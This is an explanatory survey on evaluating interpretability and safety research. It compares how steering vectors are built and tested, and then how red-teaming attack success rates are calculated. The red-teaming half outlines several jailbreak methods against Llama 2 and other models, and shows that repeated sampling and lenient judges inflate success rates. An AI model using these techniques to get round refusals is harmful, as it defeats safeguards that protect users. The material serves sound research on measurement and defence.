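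In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge and propose a common framework with formulas for necessity, sufficiency and sensitivity to settings. The formulas for necessity and sufficiency involve replacing activations with "some reference values", but don't specify whether to use zero, an average or another prompt's activations.

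## Different constructions and different tests of steering vectors

Unlike patching, steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the input:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and token, v is the steering vector, and the coefficient α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the chosen behaviour. Studies that use this formula can differ in how they obtain v, where and how strongly they add it, and how they test whether it worked.

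### Three ways to build a vector

Activation Addition, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on both, saves the activations at one layer, and subtracts:

v = h(Love) − h(Hate)

A single pair is a noisy source, because v also picks up every other difference between the two prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from Nina Rimsky and colleagues, averages over many pairs:

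1. The researcher collects questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), a question might ask whether the model authorises a change to its programming, with "Yes" and "No" as the options.
2. The model processes each question twice, once with each answer appended, and the software saves the activation at the answer.
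3. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Representation Engineering, from Andy Zou and colleagues, looks for the direction in which activations differ most. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The researcher puts texts into a template such as "Consider the amount of honesty in the following: … The amount of honesty is".
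2. The software saves the activation at the last token, where the model is about to give its answer.
3. The researcher pairs up the texts and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other.
4. The steering vector is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most.

The mean difference and the principal component can be perpendicular. For example, activations might consist of two numbers, the first tracking honesty and the second formality. There are four pairs of texts, each with an honest and a dishonest text in random order. The honest text is 1 higher on the first number in every pair, while on the second it is 3 higher in two pairs and 3 lower in the other two. The mean difference, honest minus dishonest, is (1, 0) because the differences in formality cancel out. The principal component is (0, 1) because the pairs differ most in formality.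 If formality differed by only 0.5, both methods would give (1, 0).

*AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared steering methods in a real model. It built vectors for 500 concepts from the same examples, scaled them to the same length, and tuned the strength separately for each method. A language model then scored the steered text from 0 to 2. The difference in means averaged 0.239 and the principal component of paired differences averaged 0.127, so the construction clearly mattered on this test. Using only the positive examples for the principal component, rather than all of them, made no significant difference.

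The names are a poor guide to these procedures. Wu and colleagues' "DiffMean" is a difference of means, which on matched pairs equals the mean of the differences that CAA computes. With one pair, CAA's formula becomes that of Activation Addition. "Representation engineering" covers much more than principal components. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, survey over 130 papers on methods they group under this term, including some that change a model's weights. Bartoszcze and colleagues give a formula that removes the direction v from the activation instead of adding it.

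### The remaining settings

Two more studies show how much specifications can differ even when the construction is the same. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for how strongly CAA could steer four models without much loss of general ability. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether CAA vectors act on the meaning of an answer or on the letter that labels it. The last column of the table shows how the AxBench study used the difference in means.

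| Setting | Raj | Gao and colleagues, main experiment | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 204 to 900 pairs per behaviour | Up to 2,048 pairs per contrast | 72 positive and 72 negative texts per concept |
| Token read | The answer | The last token before the answer | Every token |
| Layer | Chosen by search for each behaviour | About 75% of the way through the model | Two fixed layers per model |
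| Tokens steered | From the start of the answer onwards | The last token before the answer | Every token |
| Length of v | Average over seven behaviours at that layer | Unchanged | 1 |
| Coefficient | −2 to 2, subject to a limit on lost ability | 0.8 | Best of 14 for each concept |

The number of examples ranges from one pair in Activation Addition to about two thousand. More examples don't always help. When Wu and colleagues trained one of their own steering methods on 6 to 144 examples, performance levelled off as the number grew.

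The same coefficient can mean very different strengths. Suppose that v has a length of 4 and α is 1. Where activations have a typical length of 20, this moves them by 20% of their length, but where they have a typical length of 100, it moves them by only 4%. Raj therefore reports a relative strength:

η = |α| × (length of v) / (average length of the activations)

The best layer also varies between models. In Raj's search, it was between 11 and 13 for every behaviour in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. A study that used Llama's best layer number for Qwen would probably underestimate how well Qwen can be steered.

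### What counts as success

Researchers have measured the effect of steering in at least five ways. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes several of them. Rimsky and colleagues measured the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matches the behaviour, while Daniel Tan and colleagues used the difference between the logits of the two answers. Turner and colleagues steered a model towards weddings and counted words like "bride" and "honeymoon" in its output. Other studies use a language model to judge the generated text. Pres and colleagues measured the probability that the steered model assigns to replies written by someone else.

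One of their examples shows why a single generated text can mislead. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-term rewards and had it complete a sentence about getting a car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it preferred the "latter" option, which made the steering look like a failure. Steering had raised the probability of "latter" from 31% to 39%, but it had also raised "immediate" from outside the ten most likely words to 39%. Another random seed could therefore have produced the short-term answer.

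A model steered with a corrigibility vector authorised a change to its programming when the prompt listed "Yes" and "No" as options, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is one example, but a test on prewritten replies to 50 open-ended prompts also gave mixed results. Among the replies on which the unsteered model's preference was weakest, steering made incorrigible replies less likely, by 0.04 on a normalised log-likelihood scale, but did not make corrigible ones more likely (a change of −0.01).

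### Multiple-choice answers against free text

Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA vectors for three behaviours in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The multiple-choice figure is the change in the log-likelihood margin between the two answers. The open-ended figure is the change in the median of three language model judges' scores on a 0-to-10 scale. Positive numbers mean more of the behaviour.

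| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | 95% interval, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 2 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 | 1.66 to 3.82 |
| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 | −0.65 to 1.24 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.44 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 | −0.96 to 0.04 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 | −0.04 to 1.13 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 | 1.00 to 2.55 |

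A researcher who tested only with multiple-choice questions would keep the refusal vector and discard the sycophancy vector, while one who looked only at free-text answers would do the opposite. For hallucination, the two formats agree on average, but the free-text effect comes almost entirely from the larger model.

The scoring seems sound, since the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human raters on 180 responses. But the two tests differed in steering strength as well as format. The multiple-choice test used coefficients of −1 and 1, and the open-ended test used −2 and 2. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the difference in strength, although it would be odd for the refusal vector to have less effect at a larger coefficient.

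Raj's experiment used the same layer and coefficient in both formats, so it avoids this problem. On new multiple-choice questions, 48 of 55 steering settings still clearly moved the behaviour in the intended direction. Raj then had a language model score free text for three of the seven behaviours from 0 to 4, and averaged the scores over the four models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
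|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The sycophancy vector could both increase and reduce sycophancy. The refusal vector could reduce refusals but not increase them, and the hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination in both directions. Nobody checked these scores against human ratings, and each behaviour was tested on only 24 prompts. Raj also had to exclude 12 of 288 sets of responses because at least one response in each set never ended, a failure that multiple-choice tests could not have detected.

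Both studies found that adding a refusal vector can work on multiple-choice questions without making a model refuse more in free text. Their results differ for sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, where the published vectors failed and the newly built ones worked. The cause of this disagreement can't be isolated because the studies differ in their models, layers, vector lengths, coefficients, prompts and judges.

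### Changing what the letters mean

A steering vector built from multiple-choice answers could raise a multiple-choice score without having much to do with the behaviour, perhaps just by making the model prefer the letter that was correct in the examples used to build the vector. Gao and colleagues tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

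The vectors were built from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. The letters were then reassigned while the vectors stayed fixed. For example, A might now mean expected, B taboo and C normal. If a vector meant to move answers from taboo to expected encodes the meanings of the labels, it should now raise A relative to B. If it encodes the letters, it should still raise C relative to A.

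The table gives the average effect over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended labels |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
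| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under the original assignment, the two explanations predict the same result, so the usual test cannot distinguish between them. Under every other assignment, the vectors affected the original letters more than the intended labels. In two cases, they pushed the model away from the label they were meant to promote.

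Several other settings changed this result. The effect on the letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale when the researchers read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, instead of just before the answer. With vectors of equal length, the effect on the labels was larger than the effect on the letters by 0.061 halfway through the model, but the effect on the letters was larger by 0.236 three quarters of the way through. The conclusion that a vector follows letters rather than meanings can therefore depend on the layer.

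On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the vectors followed the labels under all five reassignments. This suggests that the result depends on the task, but the choice of layer could explain some or all of the reversal. In three of the four models, the researchers had also moved the steering to about the middle of the model, where the NormBank vectors followed the labels as well.

The researchers also built a vector that depended less on the answer letters by averaging over all six ways of assigning letters to the labels. On the original test, it scored worse than the ordinary CAA vector, 1.26 against 4.62. The ranking reversed when the model had to answer with the label itself instead of a letter, with the averaged vector scoring 3.91 and the ordinary one 2.85.

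The evidence doesn't support the same explanation for the refusal results. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters A and B in the tests of the published vectors for refusal and hallucination, the effect stayed at 94% to 110% of its original size. The refusal vector moves the model towards the refusing option, whichever letter that option has, but it doesn't make the model refuse more when there are no options.

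### Sparse autoencoders on AxBench

AxBench is central to a disagreement about another source of steering vectors, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. A language model then labels each feature, for example as "baseball", based on the texts that activate it. To steer towards baseball, a researcher adds that feature's direction to the model's activations.

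Wu and colleagues had a language model score each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the combined score 0. Prompting averaged 0.894 over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.615 for the fine-tuning method LoRA, 0.239 for the difference in means and 0.165 for SAEs. Steering's low ranking conflicts with the survey by Wehner and colleagues, who concluded from published comparisons that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning.

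*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. On several sets of concepts, its SAE features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original paper, but worse than prompting. The two papers differ in many settings.

| Setting | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
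| SAEs | Those with published labels | The sparsest available |
| Source of labels | Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini | Tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange forums |
| Features tested | Sampled from the published list | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag |
| Intervention | Add the feature's direction | Set the feature to a fixed value |
| Strength | Best of 14 per concept | Best of 20 per feature |
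| Instructions per concept | 5 to choose the strength, 5 to test | 20, with repeated cross-validation |
| Baselines | Run on the same concepts | Mostly copied from the original paper |

The two studies differ less in their choice of strength than they might seem to. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the original study used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every concept.

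Jørgensen and Hansen used their own procedure to test 100 random features with their published labels. The scores were largely consistent with the original ones, so setting a feature to a fixed value, using other layers and testing on more instructions can't account for much of the improvement. They also varied the sparsity of the SAEs, which had little effect.

The remaining explanation is the selection of features and labels. Jørgensen and Hansen matched tags to features by checking how well a feature's activity in a post predicts that the post has the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. Removing the filter for influence on the output reduced performance only modestly. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so part of the improvement comes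 from choosing features that steer better, not just from the new labels.

Wu and colleagues also tried a form of selection. For each concept, they chose the feature that best detected it in labelled examples, but this did not help (0.157 with selection, 0.165 without). They had to find a feature for every concept on their list, even if some had no good match, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop such concepts. This is probably the most important difference, although neither paper tests it directly.

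If so, both results can be right, because one paper estimates how well a typical labelled feature steers towards its label and the other estimates how well the best matches do. Wu and colleagues themselves attributed part of the SAEs' poor performance to the quality of the labels.

It is less clear whether SAEs now beat the baselines. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler. LoRA and the difference in means might have improved as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun them. They do point out that on the concept score alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting had mostly closed, which easier labels can't fully explain. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven of the eleven forums, and it still worked on the other layer, but not on Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs.

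The judge also adds noise. Steering with a feature labeled "ornithology" turned a biography of Walt Disney into the life of a plain little bird that grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this text 0 for the concept, and therefore 0 overall.

### Different vectors with the same effect

In the examples so far, vectors with the same name do different things, but vectors with different names also sometimes do the same thing. Two vectors are procedurally equivalent if researchers obtained them by the same steps with the same settings. They are functionally equivalent if they have the same effects, within some margin, on a stated set of inputs and measures. Neither kind of equivalence guarantees the other, except that repeating every step exactly, with the same data and random seed, produces the same vector.

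In one example of functional similarity, Gao and colleagues split each of their CAA vectors into two perpendicular parts. The first part lay in the few directions that most affect the model's choice between answer letters, and the second was the remainder. The first part made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on that choice, while the second kept 1.0%.

These figures imply that two vectors can point in nearly opposite directions and still do the same thing. Take a vector of length 1 and reverse the sign of the inactive part. The cosine similarity between the old vector and the new one, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, is

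0.154 − 0.846 = −0.69

The new vector should still keep about 95% of the effect (96.3% minus 1.0%) if the effects of the two parts are additive. They nearly are, since the separate effects sum to 97.2% of the whole vector's effect.

The reason is that a model's output responds to only some of the directions in its activations. For a small push, the change in an output is approximately

change ≈ α (g · v)

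where g is the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. Adding any vector perpendicular to g to v leaves g · v as it was. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so a single output leaves 4,095 dimensions in which v can vary freely. Considering more prompts and outputs adds more constraints, but perhaps not many. In the models that Gao and colleagues tested, between 4 and 16 directions captured over 90% of the squared gradients for the choice of letter. The approximation gets worse as the push gets stronger. Its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the actual changes at a coefficient of 0.2, and at 0.83 at 0.8.

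As a result, a model's behaviour does not determine which vector produced it. Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath (2026) call this the non-identifiability of steering vectors. Many other vectors would have succeeded too, so a successful steering experiment is weak evidence that v is the model's own representation of honesty or refusal.

Steering vectors built by different procedures can produce similar results as long as they match in the directions that affect the output. Gao and colleagues built another vector by averaging the gradients for the choice between letters, without contrasting taboo and expected scenarios. Its cosine similarity with the CAA vector was only 0.33, but it led to the same conclusion because it also affected the letters more than the labels. At equal length, its effect on the letters was about twice that of the CAA vector (0.417 versus 0.215), so a smaller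 coefficient would probably make the two effects similar.

Cosine similarity between steering vectors is a poor substitute for testing what the vectors do. Raj steered models with the vector for one behaviour and measured another, for 1,176 combinations of behaviours, models and layers. Steering one behaviour tended to raise the other more when their vectors were more similar, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04, so similarity was almost no help in predicting the size of the effect.

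### Whether a small difference means equivalence

Suppose one vector raises a sycophancy score by 1.0 and another raises it by 1.1. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 0.9, the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a large advantage for either vector. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.3, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. This usually takes more data than testing for a difference, and a study with few prompts can easily find no significant difference between vectors that are not equivalent.

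Methods that score almost the same on one test may still differ on another. AxBench also tests whether a vector can detect a concept in a text. The difference in means, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) and a method that Wu and colleagues developed scored 0.942, 0.940 and 0.938 respectively, where 1 is perfect, with no significant differences. When the same three methods were used to steer the model, they scored 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543.

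The whole CAA vector and its small active part seemed nearly the same in the letter experiment, but they differ on other measures. The active part kept 96.3% of the whole vector's effect on the letters but only 61% of the already small effect on the intended labels. When the options were numbered instead of lettered, it kept 83% of the effect on the choice of option.

Steering vectors can also differ in their side effects. Raj chose steering strengths that appeared to lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The same settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.2 points on average, though the evidence for a drop was clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Two vectors that match on the target behaviour and on those three tests could still differ greatly in how well the model does mathematics.

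## What attack success rates measure in red-teaming

Unlike steering studies, which share a formula, red-teaming studies often share only a metric, the attack success rate. Researchers calculate it in several ways, from exercises that may have little else in common.

### Activities that share the name

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy, and to American Cold War simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Security specialists later used the term for staged attacks on computer systems. Majumdar and colleagues regard red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anyone builds a system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI. By that standard, much of what AI developers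 call red-teaming is only a search for flaws in a finished model.

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found little agreement beyond that. They compared six public exercises on systems including GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat. Some used handpicked experts in fields such as national security, some used crowdworkers or visitors to a hacker conference, and some used language models as the attackers. The choice of attackers affected what the exercises found. Crowdworkers with limited time tended to return to topics where harmful output was easy to get, so harder topics could go untested.

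A success rate suits some kinds of red-teaming better than others. Automated scoring yields a rate directly, because a program sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests and a judge marks the responses. In an open-ended search, people look for failures that nobody has listed in advance, so there is no obvious total to divide by. An expert may spend weeks on one danger and report a single serious failure.

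Practitioners also disagree about what red-teaming involves. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 of them in China for *Organization Matters*. Staff at outsourcing firms described simulating hackers to find security flaws, while a technology company employee described testing how systems and users react. At one social media platform, a team checked automatically generated comments against an assigned list of keywords. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, mostly academics, for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through possible prompts and cared about success rates, coverage and diversity. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content and used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged.

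### The effect of the instructions

Even in exercises of the same type, red-teamers can receive different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions varied, such as their length and whether they defined harm. The instructions for two exercises may differ on almost all of these dimensions, even when both exercises target the same class of harm in the same system.

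To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human red-teamers. They adapted each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacking model, attack method and judge stayed the same.

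| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad area of harm / narrower area / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the first. Whether a version had examples or a definition depended on which of the five originals it came from, so other features of those originals could explain the difference. The researchers did deliberately vary the kind of harm, and it mattered nearly as much as the target model. A difference of one standard deviation between kinds of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for target models. An exercise may therefore find few failures because of its instructions as well as the safety of the model.

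### The estimand behind a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when researchers can meaningfully compare two attack success rates. They begin with the estimand, which in red-teaming depends on a threat model with three parts:

- success criterion (s): the rule for which responses to a harmful request count as undesirable
- distribution of goals (D): the population of harmful requests that the tested ones should represent
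- conditions (C): the attacker's access, resources, information and other constraints

A further choice is how to combine the results of several attempts at one goal. Together, these choices define the attack success probability:

α = the probability that an attack under C succeeds, according to s, on a goal drawn from D

Researchers don't observe α directly, so they estimate it with the attack success rate, using a list of requests in place of D and a judge in place of s.

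Comparing two rates makes sense if the comparison meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim in question. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand.

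An attack success rate can be measured precisely and still have nothing to do with safety. For example, researchers could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count those responses perfectly.

Comparing estimands and comparing specifications are different tests of whether two studies measured the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test for toxic speech needs different material in English and in French, although both versions can measure the same concept. Identical procedures can also measure different things. If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's questions, rerunning the benchmark unchanged no longer measures what it did before. Matching every setting is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison of attack success rates.

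### Three rates from the same eight attacks

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals for which an attack works, not the share of attacks that work. Suppose researchers test two prompt templates on four goals. Template A works on the first and second goals, and template B works only on the third, so at least one template works on three of the four goals.

| What the researchers count | Success rate |
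|---|---|
| Individual attacks that succeed | 3 of 8, or 37.5% |
| Goals achieved by the best single template | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Goals achieved by at least one template | 3 of 4, or 75% |

Papers even use the more specific term "Top-1" for different calculations. Junjie Chu and colleagues use it for the share of goals on which at least one attempt works, as in the last row. Jiahao Yu and colleagues use it for the rate of the best single template, as in the row above that. Researchers also differ in whether they choose the best template on the same goals they report results for. If they do, the rate will probably overstate how well the template works on new goals. Chouldechova and colleagues often found the definition ambiguous and the calculation missing from the published code, so readers may not be able to tell which rate a paper reports.

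### One response against 392

The main example in their paper comes from a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates against Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for a new method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and collects many responses under different sampling settings. GCG runs an automated search for text to add to the request.

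For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG searched for 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues collected only one response per goal, using the final version of the request. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the share for which the one response collected succeeds. The scoring model can miss a successful response, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the rate only modestly.

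A short derivation shows how much the number of responses can matter. Let p be the probability that one response to a given request succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent:

1. One response fails with probability 1 − p.
2. All K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K.
3. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the result is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98.

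| Success probability per response | 1 response | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The model and the request are the same across each row, so the increase doesn't come from a more effective attack. Generation Exploitation could still be better than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful on a goal if any of 392 versions from its 500 search steps succeeded.

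The formula also cannot convert a published single-response rate into a rate for many responses, because p differs between goals. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The attack success rate is 20% with either one response or 49 responses per request. If the model instead complies with every request 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the rate with 49 responses is over 99.9%.

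Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Llama 2 13B Chat. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each sampling setting. The single-response success rate stayed near 0.2 except under the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 rose as sampling became more random. For many requests, more randomness made the model less likely to comply, but for others it raised the chance of success from almost none to a small one. Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings make models more vulnerable, but for this model that is mostly true when an attacker can try many times.

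### A ranking that depends on the number of attempts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They tested two jailbreaks on the model Vicuna-7B with 50 requests. DeepInception sets the request in a fictional story, and the other jailbreak rephrases it repeatedly.

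| Attack | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (1 response) | 66% (5 responses) |
| Rephrasing | 64% (5 searches, up to 25 responses) | 16% (1 search, up to 5 responses) |

Rephrasing led by 32 percentage points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. The revision reduced both the number of responses and the number of separate searches for rephrasing. Together, these two choices matter to the result, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment and do not claim statistical significance.

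If every request had the same 32% chance of success per response under DeepInception, at least one of five responses would succeed for about 85% of requests (1 − 0.68⁵). The observed rate of 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others. Unlike a success rate for a single number of attempts, the curve that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, which gives the rate at each number of attempts, would show this variation.

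### Repeating the plain request

Unequal numbers of attempts also make it hard to tell whether an elaborate attack works better than simply sending the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but tested the unmodified request, their baseline, with a single response.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with the same 160 requests and 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had a success rate of 88% (±4 percentage points), and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because they used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree in most cases.

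The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is a reason to take that caveat seriously. They also sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, collected 100 responses to each, and scored the results with three judges. In their main benchmark, which used one response per request, the rate was 0% with all three judges.

| Judge | Rate with 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase) | 100% |
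| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Language model with a scoring rubric | 50% |

One of the researchers also read the responses and counted successes for about 42% of the requests, using informal criteria. Some responses that passed as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from Huang and colleagues for their 0.83, so a stricter judge might have lowered that figure substantially, and might also have lowered the 0.88. Repeated sampling still raised the rate a lot under every judge, so a single response is too weak a baseline for an attack that gets 50 attempts.

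### How judge errors bias a comparison

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, a judge can make one system look more vulnerable than another. Two error rates matter. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per goal, a fraction α of responses are real successes and 1 − α are failures. The expected attack success rate is therefore

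expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, A and B, where α is 0.5 for both. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system, yet the expected rates are 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These figures imply the following error rates:

| System | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
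| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge is more likely to mark B's responses as successful, perhaps because of their style. Testing more goals would make the false difference look more certain. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem, since that accuracy is the same for both.

If the error rates are known, solving the equation for α removes the bias:

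α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula, which dates from 1978, with error rates estimated from a sample of human-labelled responses. Researchers would need such a sample for each system or attack they compare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the sample is small. The correction also magnifies errors in the measured rate if the judge is poor. When TPR exceeds FPR by only 0.1, an error of 0.02 in that rate becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimate of α.

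There is evidence that judges' error rates differ between systems. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. With a rule-based judge, their attack succeeded on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

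Error rates can also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% according to keyword matching, the highest of eight attacks, and 2.7% according to the language model with a rubric, the lowest. They read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, although they give the attacker nothing useful.

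### How reliable judges are

Better judges reduce the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of responses with human labels. The best, JADES, agreed with the labels on 92.3% of responses in one set and 95.2% in the other. It divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Each set came from a team that had also built one of the judges, which could favour that judge, but JADES came first on both.

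*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges it tested were only slightly better than chance. The two results are compatible because the judges were tested on different kinds of responses. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that judges get right. The main accuracy test also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

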